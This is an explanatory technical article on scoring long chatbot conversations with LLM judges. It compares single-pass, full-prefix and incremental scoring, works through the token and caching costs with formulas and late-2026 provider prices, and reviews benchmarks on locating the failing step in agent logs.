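# Scoring Long AI Conversations with LLM Judges: Cost, Incremental Scoring and Reproducibility

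## What does it mean to score a long conversation with a judge model?

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or classify the output of an AI system. The judge receives text and instructions and returns a grade, a label or a choice between two candidates, usually with a short justification. Developers use judges because chatbots and AI agents produce far more conversation than people can read.

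The method became popular through work on very short conversations. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 questions with one follow-up each, then had GPT-4 grade every answer out of ten and choose between pairs of answers. Excluding ties, its choices matched those of human experts 85% of the time, while two experts matched each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%.

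Conversations with assistants now often run much longer than two turns. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a study of undesirable behaviour in chatbots, defines a turn as one user message and the reply that follows it. In a long conversation, a late reply can be wrong because of something the assistant wrote much earlier, so a scorer needs some access to the earlier text. Most of the design choices in this field concern how to provide that access.

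### Tokens, context windows and rubrics

Language models process text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts one token of English at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, so a 150-word reply is roughly 200 tokens. Providers charge for input tokens (the prompt, which for a judge includes the transcript) and output tokens (what the model generates, including the verdict and any hidden reasoning).

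The context window is all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, its current models have windows of one million tokens, which is about 750,000 English words. Almost any chat fits, so space rarely prevents a judge from scoring a long conversation. However, Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the window fills. The cost also grows faster than the conversation if the judge starts again from the first turn every time.

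The judge's instructions normally include a rubric, which lists the qualities to look for and the scale to use. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for agents that call software tools during a dialogue, has a fairly typical rubric with five aspects: consistency with the tools' outputs, relevance, efficiency, correctness of the final answer, and adaptability to clarifications and corrections. A separate judge call scores each aspect as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Correctness counts for 30% of the total, adaptability for 10% and the other aspects for 20% each, so a dialogue that gets 0.5 for consistency and 1 for everything else scores 0.9. *ToolTurns* does not interpret small differences in the second decimal place because the steps are so coarse, and also because the judge can give a different score when it is called again with an identical prompt.

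That 0.9 is a session-level score, which covers the whole conversation, while a turn-level score covers one turn. *CIRCLED* (2026), a dataset of dialogues in which a user searches for an image, compared a judge's session-level scores with human ratings. The judge rated sessions from 1 to 5 on naturalness, coherence, progress towards the goal, low redundancy and overall quality. On 50 sessions, its overall ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human ratings, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. When the ratings were averaged within each of the four sources the sessions came from, the judge and humans ranked the sources identically. In this test, the judge was therefore more reliable for comparing collections of dialogues than for comparing individual dialogues.

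### Embeddings and triples

Some scorers keep a compressed record of the conversation instead of its text. One such record is an embedding, a list of numbers made so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists is cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the product of their lengths as vectors.

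cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose "You can return the headphones within 30 days" becomes (3, 4), "Returns for the headphones close after 14 days" becomes (4, 3), and "We deliver on Saturdays" becomes (4, −3). Each vector has length 5. The first two sentences have a similarity of (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, and the first and third have (12 − 12) / 25 = 0.

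The invented numbers show how the two sentences about returns can contradict each other and still come out almost identical, because they share a topic. Cosine similarity is good at detecting when a reply has gone off topic but poor at detecting a changed number. Embeddings can also support other kinds of scoring. *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to turn the embedding of a whole dialogue into a quality score, as a cheaper substitute for a panel of five LLM judges.

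A knowledge graph stores facts more explicitly, as triples of subject, relation and object. The first sentence above would become (headphones, return period, 30 days). Subjects and objects are nodes, and relations are labelled links between them. *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) uses a language model as an extractor, which turns each message into triples but gives no verdict. A program then adds the triples to a graph, marks each with its turn number, and compares new facts with old ones. A later triple (headphones, return period, 14 days) has the same subject and relation but a different object. Whether that counts as a conflict depends on the relation. Headphones can come in two colours but have only one return period, so the extractor also labels each triple by whether several values can hold at once.

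### Four procedures on one chat

In a hypothetical five-turn conversation, a customer first asks a shop's assistant whether some headphones work with an older phone, and the assistant confirms that they do. In turn 2 the assistant says the return period is 30 days. Turns 3 and 4 deal with colours and delivery. In turn 5 the customer says the headphones are a present for a birthday in three weeks and asks whether the recipient could still return them. The assistant replies, clearly and politely, that the return period is 14 days.

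| Procedure | Input when turn 5 is scored | Is the 30-day answer in it? |
|---|---|---|
| Judging each reply alone | Turn 5 | No |
| Judging the whole transcript once | Turns 1 to 5, in the only call | Yes |
| Full-prefix judging | Turns 1 to 5, in the last of five calls | Yes |
| Incremental scoring | Turn 5 and the stored state | Only if the state kept it |

A judge that receives turn 5 alone will probably give it a high score, because the reply answers the question and nothing in the prompt conflicts with it. A stronger judge would do no better, since the missing information is in turn 2. Scoring each reply alone can still work when the relevant history is tracked separately. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants keep following instructions, such as a rule to be snarky in every response. Its judge checks each reply separately against each instruction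 in force. The benchmark keeps a list of those instructions, but a shop has no such list of everything its assistant has promised. On replies written deliberately to obey or break an instruction, the judge chosen for *SEQUOR* was right 93.55% of the time.

Judging the whole transcript once shows the judge both statements about returns. Zheng and colleagues found that this matters even with two turns. When they split a conversation into two prompts, GPT-4 had trouble locating the assistant's earlier response, and showing complete conversations in one prompt greatly reduced the problem. The drawback is that the shop gets the verdict only after the customer has gone. A session-level score may also hide the error, since four good turns and one bad one can average out to a respectable score.

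Full-prefix judging calls the judge after every turn and gives it the prefix, which is the conversation from the first turn up to and including that turn. The first call contains turn 1, the second contains turns 1 and 2, and so on. In the shop chat, the first four scores should be good and the fifth should drop because the contradictory reply appears in that turn. *Asking Forever* (2026), a study of models that prolong conversations unnecessarily, gives a judge the history after each turn and asks it to decide whether the assistant has completely answered the user's initial query. To shorten the judge's input, *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), a platform for choosing which model should answer each turn, cuts every earlier message to 1,000 characters. The judge can still see the topic and style of the conversation, but it could miss a return period mentioned late in a long message.

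Incremental scoring replaces the earlier transcript with state, which is whatever the scorer has kept from previous turns. If the state is a graph containing (headphones, return period, 30 days), the scorer can catch the conflict between turns 2 and 5 without rereading turn 2. If the extractor missed that fact, the scorer is in much the same position as a judge that sees only turn 5. An embedding of turn 2 would show that both replies concern returns. A stored verdict that turn 2 was "helpful and clear" would not help. The choice of state limits which errors the scorer can find later, and the designer has to make it before knowing what those errors will be.

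### Why score every turn?

One reason to score a conversation turn by turn is to find where a failure began. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models in eight-turn coding conversations in which the requirements kept changing. Depending on the model, 40–73% of tasks lost behaviour that had been correct. Most losses came in the early turns, and later turns rarely restored what had broken. The paper measured pass rates, not judge scores, but the same limitation applies to both. A score taken only at turn 8 would show that the program was broken but not which request had broken it.

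Scoring every turn can also raise an alarm while there is still time to act. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three LLM judges rate how relevant each turn was to the failure in failed conversations from five datasets, ranging from customer support to tool-using agents. Only 4.7–11.3% of turns received a high rating. On average, the first highly rated turn came 59–84% of the way through, depending on the dataset. An alarm at that point would leave about a sixth to two-fifths of the conversation for a person to step in. This is probably optimistic, since the judges rated the turns in hindsight and a live monitor might not recognise the same turn as a warning. Baidya and colleagues list calling a judge on each prefix of the conversation among the existing ways to build such a monitor, but object to the expense.

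Gradual decline is harder to spot because there may be no single turn where something goes wrong. Canaverde and colleagues measured it over 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. When users gave one instruction at the start, the models' average accuracy in following it fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. When users added further instructions along the way, it fell by 63%. When a new instruction replaced an old one, accuracy returned to its starting level and then often declined faster than before. A single score for the whole conversation would have hidden these rises and falls.

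The size of the decline varies widely between models and tasks. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested eight models and found that spreading a task over several turns, instead of stating it all at once, lowered mean accuracy by 36.3 percentage points. Yet GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy in every multi-turn coding condition. Long conversations don't always make a model worse, so developers have to measure the effect for the model and task they care about.

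A score meant for use during a conversation also must not depend on later turns. Shil and Samui call this rule causality: the score Q_t for turn t may depend only on the prefix D_{1:t}. Suppose the shop's real return period is 14 days, so turn 2 was false and turn 5 corrected it. A judge with the finished transcript might go back and lower the score for turn 2, but a live scorer without the shop's policy had no grounds for doing so at the time. Full-prefix judging and incremental scoring can both satisfy the rule, provided nobody revises the old scores. Asking a judge for five turn-level scores after the chat has ended breaks it. Such scores are fine for diagnosis, but they can't show how well an alarm would have worked during the chat.

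### How well do current judges find a flawed turn?

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on multi-turn conversations. Each item is a pair of conversations about the same reference document, drawn from machine learning, biomedicine or finance. A language model writes both conversations and plants one flaw in one turn of one of them. There are seven types of flaw, including evasion, a fabricated answer, a forgotten instruction and self-contradiction. The paper's example of self-contradiction is an assistant that states a fact in turn 2 and contradicts it in turn 5, which is exactly the shop's problem.

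The judge must identify the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw, and gets credit only if all three are right. This is a much stricter test than picking the better conversation, which a judge could get right half the time by guessing. Of 1,200 generated pairs, 652 passed the checks and filtering. Tang and colleagues then ran 21 judges and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess, treating each attempt at a pair as a match between the judge and the pair. The ratings ranged from 1959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 762 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model.

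The pairs have ratings as well, and those in which the assistant should have asked a clarifying question have a median rating of 1525. On a pair with that rating, the fitted model implies that Gemini 3.1 Pro gets everything right about 92% of the time and gpt-oss-20b about 1% of the time. Part of the gap arises because judges had to name the flaw, and weaker judges tended to label everything as evasion. But the order of the judges hardly changed when Tang and colleagues dropped the flaw type from the test.

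Some rankings are less reliable. GPT-5.5 ranked second on conversations it had generated. When Claude Opus 4.7 generated the conversations instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the other 19 judges kept nearly the same order. Anyone choosing a judge should probably avoid the model that generated the conversations.

In a variant of the test that is closer to ordinary scoring, each judge rated one conversation at a time from 1 to 10. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the clean conversations more than four points higher than the flawed ones, but the gap was under one point for the three weakest judges. A threshold set on those judges' scores would miss many flawed conversations or flag many clean ones. This variant also used finished conversations, so *RankJudge* does not show how well the same judges would score prefixes, where the flawed turn may not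 have happened yet.

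## How fast does the cost grow when every prefix is judged?

Full-prefix judging is expensive because the judge rereads earlier turns in each new call. It reads the first turn in every call, the second turn in every call but one, and the last turn only once. If all turns have the same length, the total is simple to calculate.

### Counting the tokens

Let a conversation have T turns of n tokens each, and let the judge's instructions, including the rubric, take C tokens. Judging the finished transcript once requires this many input tokens:

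C + nT

Full-prefix judging makes T calls. The call after turn t contains the instructions and t turns, or C + nt tokens, so the calls add up to

(C + n) + (C + 2n) + … + (C + Tn) = TC + nT(T + 1)/2

With 500 tokens per turn (n), 1,000 tokens of instructions (C) and 100 turns (T), one pass takes 51,000 tokens. Judging every prefix takes 100,000 tokens of instructions and 2,525,000 tokens of transcript, for a total of 2,625,000, or about 51 times as many as one pass. At 200 turns, one pass takes 101,000 tokens and judging every prefix takes 10,250,000. Doubling the number of turns therefore roughly doubles the tokens needed for one pass and quadruples the tokens needed to judge every prefix.

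Real turns vary in length, and long early turns cost the most because the judge reads turn i of a T-turn conversation T − i + 1 times. A 10,000-token document pasted into turn 1 of a 100-turn chat adds a million tokens to the judge's input, while the same document in turn 100 adds only 10,000.

Extra rubrics and repeated calls multiply the token count. *ToolTurns* uses a separate call for each of its five aspects. A developer who did that after every turn, and made each call three times to average out the judge's inconsistency, would need 15 × 2,625,000, or about 39 million tokens. Asking for all five scores in one call avoids most of the fivefold increase, but the score for one aspect might then affect the others.

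Output tokens add to the cost. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's current models have the same one-to-five price ratio. If each verdict takes v output tokens, the judge's output over T turns costs as much as 5vT input tokens. For 200-token verdicts on 100 turns, that is 100,000 input tokens, which is small compared with 2,625,000. Output becomes a much larger share of the total cost once caching lowers the price of input.

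### How prompt caching works

Almost all of those 2,625,000 tokens are repeats, because each call adds only one new turn to the previous call's text. Prompt caching lets the provider reuse the computation for the repeated part and charge less for it.

When a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. In an operation called attention, the layer compares each token with the keys of the tokens before it. The stronger the match, the more of the corresponding value goes into the result. A token's key and value depend on the text before it but not the text after it, so they remain valid when text is added to the end of the prompt. OpenAI's cache stores these keys and values rather than the words.

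In full-prefix judging, the model processes the instructions and turn 1 during the first call, and the provider saves the keys and values up to a marked point called a breakpoint. The second call begins with exactly the same tokens, so the provider loads the saved entry and the model processes only turn 2. The provider then saves the longer prefix for the third call, and so on.

The cache can reuse a prompt only up to the first token that differs, because a changed token alters the keys and values of everything after it. If the prompt opens with "Score the assistant's reply in turn 37", the next call changes 37 to 38, and the whole transcript after it counts as new. Putting a timestamp at the top or dropping the oldest turns to save space has the same effect. The fixed instructions should therefore come first, then the transcript, and the changing question last. Over T turns, a question of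 q tokens adds qT tokens at full price, which is only 2,000 for a 20-token question and 100 turns.

Even when the transcript comes before the question, automatic caching won't reuse it. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the system saves an entry only at a breakpoint, and automatic caching puts the breakpoint on the last block of the prompt. In a judge prompt, that block is the changing question, so the next call would find no matching entry. The developer would pay to store the transcript every time without ever reading it back. Placing the breakpoint by hand at the end of the transcript fixes this.

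OpenAI describes a related problem. If a request adds text to the message that ended the previous request, automatic caching cannot reuse the old prefix, because its endpoint now lies inside a message. A judge prompt can easily cause this, since the obvious way to write one is to paste in the transcript as a single block that grows each turn. At best, only the instructions would then match, and the total for 100 turns would fall from 2,625,000 to the equivalent of 2,535,900. The developer can avoid this by putting each turn in its own block and marking two breakpoints in every call. The breakpoint after the newest turn saves the longer prefix, and the one after the previous turn lets the system find the entry that the last call saved.

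### The total with caching

Let r be the price of a cached token as a fraction of the ordinary input price. The judge has to process every token once, which accounts for C + nT tokens at full price. All the other tokens are repeats at the reduced price:

C + nT + r[(T − 1)C + nT(T − 1)/2]

For 100 turns and r = 0.1, this is 51,000 + 0.1 × 2,574,000, or 308,400 token-equivalents (the price of that many ordinary input tokens). Caching cuts the cost by 88%, but the T² term remains, multiplied by r. Rereading costs more than the first reading after roughly 2/r turns, which is 20 turns at r = 0.1 and 80 at r = 0.025.

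An incremental scorer that reads only the new turn reprocesses only its instructions. If the instructions are cached, its cost is C + nT + r(T − 1)C, or 60,900 for 100 turns.

| Procedure, with r = 0.1 | 10 turns | 100 turns | 1,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over the finished transcript | 6,000 | 51,000 | 501,000 |
| Every prefix, no caching | 37,500 | 2,625,000 | 251,250,000 |
| Every prefix, cached | 9,150 | 308,400 | 25,575,900 |
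| New turn only, instructions cached | 6,900 | 60,900 | 600,900 |

At 10 turns, there is little reason to avoid rereading the transcript. At 100 turns, the cached full-prefix judge costs about five times as much as the scorer that reads only the new turn, and at 1,000 turns it costs about 43 times as much.

The last row assumes that the scorer's state adds no tokens to the prompt. That is true if a program checks a graph or compares embeddings outside the model. If the scorer pastes its notes into each prompt and the notes grow by 20 tokens a turn, they add 20 × T(T − 1)/2 tokens over T turns, or 99,000 over 100 turns before any discount. The cost then grows quadratically again, but with a much smaller coefficient.

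### What providers charge in late 2026

Assuming r = 0.1 is now a little pessimistic for some of the strongest models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both gone below 0.1, but they also charge extra for storing a prefix. Google Cloud's *context cache overview* lists no such surcharge for its automatic ("implicit") cache; there is a storage fee for caches that developers create themselves ("explicit" caches). In the table, 1 is the ordinary input price.

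| Provider | Reading a cached token | Storing a token | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.1; 0.05 for Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5; 0.025 for Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.25 or 2 | 5 minutes or 1 hour |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | 0.1; 0.05 for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 1.25 or 2.5 | At least 30 minutes or 12 hours |
| Google Cloud, implicit | 0.1 | 1 | At most 24 hours, usually less |
| Google Cloud, explicit | 0.1 on Gemini 2.5 and later | 1, plus a storage fee | 60 minutes unless changed |

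DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* gives one of the larger discounts, with cached input for DeepSeek-V4-Pro at a thirtieth of the normal price.

If storing costs w times the ordinary price, the first part of the formula becomes w(C + nT). For 100 turns on Claude Opus 5.5, with w = 1.25 and r = 0.05, full-prefix judging comes to 192,450 token-equivalents. At $4 per million tokens, that is $0.77, compared with $10.50 without caching. A scorer that reads only the new turn costs about $0.22. On Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model that Anthropic recommends for tasks such as classification, full-prefix judging costs only $0.26 even without caching. The choice of procedure hardly matters financially for a few hundred conversations, but it does for a company that scores millions.

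Short instructions may not qualify for the caching discount. OpenAI's current models cache nothing below 1,024 tokens, so a scorer that sends 1,000 tokens of instructions and one new turn per call would pay full price for the instructions every time, for a total of 150,000 tokens over 100 turns. Adding 24 tokens of useful guidance or examples would reach the minimum and reduce the total to the equivalent of about 61,400 full-price tokens at r = 0.1. Anthropic's minimum for its newest models is 512 tokens.

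Expiry is a bigger problem for live monitoring. Anthropic's five-minute lifetime restarts free of charge with each use, but a customer who takes six minutes to reply lets the entry lapse, and the judge then has to store the whole prefix again. If this happens on a fraction p of calls, regardless of how far the conversation has got, the effective price of a repeated token is

(1 − p)r + pw

If one call in ten misses the cache, the effective price rises from 0.1 to 0.215 at r = 0.1 and w = 1.25. At r = 0.025 and the same w, it rises nearly sixfold, from 0.025 to about 0.15. With the deepest discounts, the few calls that miss can make up most of the bill. Storing the cache for one hour costs more but is probably worth it for chats with long pauses.

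Finished transcripts involve no pauses, but the calls still have to run in order. Anthropic makes a cache entry available only once the first response begins, so a developer who sends all 100 prefixes at once will get few or no hits. Batch processing, which is slower but cheaper, has a similar drawback. Google halves the price of input tokens in batches, but half of 2,625,000 is still more than four times the 308,400 that sequential calls with caching would cost. Google also leaves the cached price of Gemini 3.1 Pro unchanged in batches, so r rises from 0.1 to 0.2.

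Very long prompts can also cost more per token. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* doubles the input and cache rates for the entire request when it has more than 272,000 input tokens. In the 1,000-turn example, the judge's input passes that threshold at turn 543. With w = 1.25 and r = 0.1, the surcharge raises the total from about 25.7 million to 43.7 million token-equivalents. Claude Haiku 5.5 prices are five times as high for prompts over 100,000 tokens. A scorer that reads 1,500 tokens at a time stays well below both thresholds.

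### What caching does not remove

In a tool-calling test measured in August 2026, reusing a cache removed 87% of the token positions that a program without a cache would have processed. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested whether small language models become more likely to repeat a tool call after seeing it fail, which required scoring many prompts that shared a long beginning and differed in a short ending. Gumaan kept one cache, cut it back to the longest beginning it had in common with the next prompt, and processed only the rest of that prompt.

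Gumaan also re-scored a random sample without the cache to check for numerical faults. The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters and ran on an ordinary processor. The 87% is a share of positions, so it depends on how much text the prompts have in common, not on the size of the model. In the 100-turn example, the repeated share is 98%. Neither figure measures the saving in time or money, because a model still does some work for a token whose key and value are already in the cache.

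Most of that work is attention, because every new token must still be compared with the keys of the whole conversation before it. *Entropic Context Shaping* (Kim, 2026) states that with caching, the computation needed to add a piece of text does not depend on the length of the context. This is correct for the number of tokens that need new keys and values, but it leaves out the comparisons with earlier keys.

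In standard attention, each token is compared with all earlier ones, so a prompt of L tokens needs about L²/2 comparisons in each layer. Over 100 turns, judging every full prefix without a cache needs about 44.9 billion comparisons per layer. With a cache, the model processes each token only once, so the total is 51,000²/2, or 1.3 billion. A scorer that reads only the instructions and the new turn needs about 63 million. Caching reduces the growth in comparisons from the cube of the number of turns to the square, and reading only the new turn makes it linear.

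Stored keys and values also take up memory in proportion to the prompt's length. Customers of a commercial provider see this mainly as expiry times and storage fees, but anyone running a judge on their own hardware has to decide which conversations to keep in the cache. *Intent-Aware Caching for Efficient LLM Serving* (Arif, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) replayed real chatbot conversations on a server with a limited cache. With room for 140,000 tokens, the common rule of discarding whatever has gone unused longest allowed only 12.2% of input tokens to be read from the cache. The paper's method, which predicts from the user's purpose whether and when a chat will continue, raised that share to 34.6%.

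These rates are far below the 98% that full-prefix judging allows in principle. A cache of 140,000 tokens would hold fewer than three of the 100-turn transcripts, and the server in that test had no information about which users would return. A developer scoring finished transcripts knows what comes next and can keep one conversation in memory until its last prefix is scored. Arif and colleagues' results are a more relevant warning for live monitoring of many chats at once.

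Caching does not reduce the number of tokens the judge generates. Many current models reason at length before answering, and providers bill that reasoning as output. Suppose a judge on Claude Opus 5.5 generates 1,000 tokens per verdict. Over 100 turns, the output costs $2.00. Full-prefix judging then costs $2.77 including cached input, compared with $2.22 for a scorer that reads only the new turn and reasons for just as long. Incremental scoring loses most of its advantage, and shortening the verdicts would save more than shortening the prompts. At 1,000 turns, the totals are about $73 and $22, and rereading earlier turns again accounts for most of the cost of full-prefix judging.

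The judge also compares each token it generates with the whole prompt, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning after each of 100 turns add about 2.6 billion comparisons, twice as many as it takes to process the cached transcript. An incremental scorer can avoid most of these comparisons by keeping the prompt short, and all of them if a program produces the score.

OpenAI discounts cached tokens but still counts them in full towards a customer's tokens-per-minute limit, so a full-prefix judge could hit that limit while its bill is still modest. Anthropic does not count cache hits towards its limits.

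### Judging every k-th turn

A developer can also make fewer calls. Judging after turns k, 2k, 3k and so on takes T/k calls if k divides T, and the input adds up to

(T/k)C + nT(T + k)/(2k)

With k = 10 and 100 turns, this is 285,000 tokens without any caching, slightly less than the cost of judging every prefix with caching at r = 0.1. Using both brings the total down to

C + nT + r[(T/k − 1)C + nT(T − k)/(2k)]

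which is 74,400 token-equivalents in the example. That is close to the 60,900 of the scorer that reads only the new turn, and the judge still sees the full transcript whenever it runs. For a fixed k the cost remains quadratic, and at 1,000 turns the same schedule costs about 3 million. To keep the cost linear, the developer has to let the gaps grow with the conversation, for example by judging after turns 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

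Checking only every k turns delays the detection of failures. If a failure is equally likely at any turn, the next check comes (k − 1)/2 turns later on average, which is 4.5 turns for k = 10, and nine turns later at worst. In the shop chat, the customer may have left with the wrong return period by then. The judge could score all ten turns separately at each check, but it would then score the first turn with the next nine in its input, which breaks the causality rule of Shil and Samui.

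Sparse judging can also cause cache misses. If customers send one message a minute, the ten turns between checks take ten minutes, so Anthropic's five-minute cache entry expires before each check. With the one-hour option, the example would cost 125,400 token-equivalents, still less than half the uncached cost. Anthropic's system also checks at most 20 blocks back for a saved prefix. If each user message and each reply is its own block, ten new turns add exactly 20 blocks and put the old entry just out of range. Adding a second breakpoint at the old position fixes this.

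### Stopping at the first failure

If the purpose is only to find out whether and where a conversation first went wrong, the judge can stop once it has found a failure. With the first failure at turn F, the input is

FC + nF(F + 1)/2

and with caching it is

C + nF + r[(F − 1)C + nF(F − 1)/2]

Because the last calls are the longest, stopping early saves a larger share of the cost than of the turns. Stopping at a failure on turn 50 of 100 reduces the uncached cost by 74%, from 2,625,000 to 687,500 tokens. With caching at r = 0.1, the cost falls from 308,400 to 92,150.

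In practice, early stopping is likely to save less, since failures often show late and most conversations may not fail. Baidya and colleagues reported first warning turns ranging from 59 to 84. In a 100-turn conversation, stopping at turn 59 saves 64% of the uncached cost, and stopping at turn 84 saves 29%. If one conversation in ten fails and the others run to the end, the overall saving is only about 3–6%. Early stopping is much more useful for a test set of known failures than for monitoring ordinary traffic.

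It also depends heavily on the judge not raising false alarms. If the judge wrongly reports a failure on 1% of sound turns, and its errors are independent, a sound conversation of 100 turns has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of finishing without a false alarm. The other 63% of such conversations would stop early with the wrong verdict. A developer could require a second call to confirm each alarm, which costs little because alarms are rare and the prefix is already in the cache. But the second call helps only when the judge does not repeat its mistake.

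Stopping also misses whatever happens after the failure, such as the recoveries and later declines that Canaverde and colleagues measured when users replaced an instruction.

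## Does judging every prefix give better judgments?

Judging every prefix gives a developer earlier verdicts, but there is little evidence that it gives more accurate ones. In the most direct tests, a judge has to find the step that made a task fail. Judging step by step has sometimes done better than a single pass over the finished log when logs were fairly short, but it did worse in the largest test on long logs. Each extra call also gives the judge another chance to raise a false alarm.

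Nearly all of this evidence comes from logs of AI agents working on tasks, not from chats with people. A step in such a log is one message or action by an agent, and the usual benchmarks contain only failed runs. The general findings probably apply to long chats, but the percentages may not.

### The Who&When experiment

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared the procedures on Who&When, a dataset of 184 annotated failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. In these systems, several language models with different roles work on one question. 126 of the logs come from teams assembled by an algorithm and have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from a hand-crafted system and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction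 would have turned the failure into a success.

GPT-4o then looked for the same agent and step in three ways. In one pass, it read the complete log and named both. Step by step, it read each growing prefix and said whether the latest action contained an error, and the search ended at the first "yes". In binary search, it said which half of the log contained the error, then read only that half and split it again until one step remained. These are the results on the hand-crafted system:

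| Method | Tokens per log | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 17,106 | 57.0% | 4.4% |
| Binary search | 34,659 | 44.0% | 6.9% |
| Step by step | 87,720 | 36.0% | 7.9% |
| Hybrid | 149,177 | 57.0% | 12.3% |
| Random guessing | – | 12.0% | 4.2% |

Step-by-step judging used five times as many tokens as one pass, even though it could stop early. It was better at finding the step but much worse at finding the responsible agent. Zhang, Yin and colleagues explain this by the context each task needs. To identify the agent, a judge has to compare the behaviour of several agents, so seeing the whole log helps. To find the step in a whole log, it has to pick one point out of a long text, and language models often miss details in long texts. In step-by-step judging, it only has to assess the latest action, which is easier.

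The hybrid used one pass to choose the agent and then checked only that agent's steps one by one. It had the best step accuracy but used more tokens than one pass and step-by-step judging combined. Skipping the other agents' steps probably removed many early false alarms, so the judge read further into each log before it stopped.

The differences in step accuracy come from very few logs. When GPT-4o had the correct answer to the original question, the percentages work out to three correct steps for one pass and four for step-by-step judging. Without the answer, which a live monitor usually doesn't have, they work out to two and five. On the shorter, algorithm-generated logs, step-by-step judging was clearly more accurate when GPT-4o had the answer (25.5% against 12.5%) but only slightly more accurate when it didn't (15.3% against 13.5%). Random guessing would have scored 19.1% on these logs.

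Step-by-step judging also lost its lead when the judge only had to land within five steps of the error. On the hand-crafted logs, one pass did this 43.1% of the time, compared with 33.6% for step-by-step judging. A developer who plans to read the steps around the flagged one anyway would have done better with the cheaper one-pass method.

### What newer judges change

Who&When has since become a standard test for later methods such as *StepFinder* (2026). *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reran the three procedures with newer models on all 184 Who&When logs and on 300 logs from a successor, Who&When Pro. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ran them on 1,140 much longer logs. The table gives the share of logs in which the judge named exactly the right step.

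| Benchmark (average steps) | Judge | One pass | Step by step | Binary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When (22) | GLM-5.2 | 17.9% | 27.2% | 31.5% |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.7% | 22.3% | 34.8% |
| | Qwen3.8-Max | 15.8% | 23.4% | 37.5% |
| Who&When Pro (8) | GLM-5.2 | 69.7% | 69.0% | 64.3% |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.3% | 66.0% | 68.3% |
| | Qwen3.8-Max | 71.7% | 71.7% | 70.3% |
| LongRCA Bench (156) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.6% | 5.3% | 3.4% |

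At first sight, the original pattern still holds on Who&When. Step-by-step judging is about 8 to 9 points more accurate than a single pass at identifying the faulty step, but 16 to 21 points less accurate at identifying the responsible agent. Binary search now finds the step most often, and in the GPT-4o experiment it used well under half as many tokens as step-by-step judging.

The result changes if an answer one step away also counts as correct. One pass then rises to 46–47% with all three models, while step-by-step judging reaches only 41–42%. Many of the one-pass judge's errors were therefore off by a single step. The likely cause is that the original one-pass prompt makes the judge count the entries from zero, while in the step-by-step procedure a program supplies the number. If that is the reason, printing a number beside every step would fix the problem with far less computation than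 rereading every prefix.

Results with the strongest models also suggest that the procedure matters less than it first appeared. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven judges on the 126 algorithm-generated logs and found that asking step by step or by binary search rarely improved on a single pass. GPT-5.5 led, finding the decisive step in 45.2% of logs, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored 45–50% over repeated runs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 43–52% for five recent GPT and Claude models on algorithm-generated logs, apparently with step-by-step prompts. The same models scored 25–39% on hand-crafted logs, but the percentages imply a sample of only 28, so the best and worst were four logs apart. These scores are much higher than GPT-4o's, but a strong judge still misses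 the decisive step in about half of the short logs.

Who&When Pro looks much easier, partly because of how its failures were created. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result if the run then failed. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) shows that such errors can leave traces. In the two agent systems that recorded their reasoning, a simple word-based classifier that read each step's reasoning separately found the error in 95–100% of logs. In one of these systems, the recorded reasoning stopped after the inserted error. General-purpose judges did not seem to use that clue, but a benchmark with errors this recognisable can't show much about the value of rereading.

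Xu and Gao also examined a test in which the judge reads growing prefixes and the first turn it flags must be the correct one. A classifier that saw only the words of the current turn tied with GPT-4.1, which read the whole prefix, at 50.3%. The classifier did better on the 108 inserted errors (65.7% to 48.1%), but GPT-4.1 did better on the 55 natural failures (54.5% to 20.0%). This is some evidence that natural failures are harder to recognise without the earlier turns, although GPT-4.1 differs from a word-based classifier in many other ways.

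### Accuracy on long logs

The order of the methods reverses on LongRCA Bench, where one pass does best and binary search does worst. The failures in this benchmark occurred naturally, and in half of the logs at least 48 steps follow the original error. Random guessing would be right about 0.6% of the time on a log of average length, so an accuracy of 7.6% is well above chance but of little practical use.

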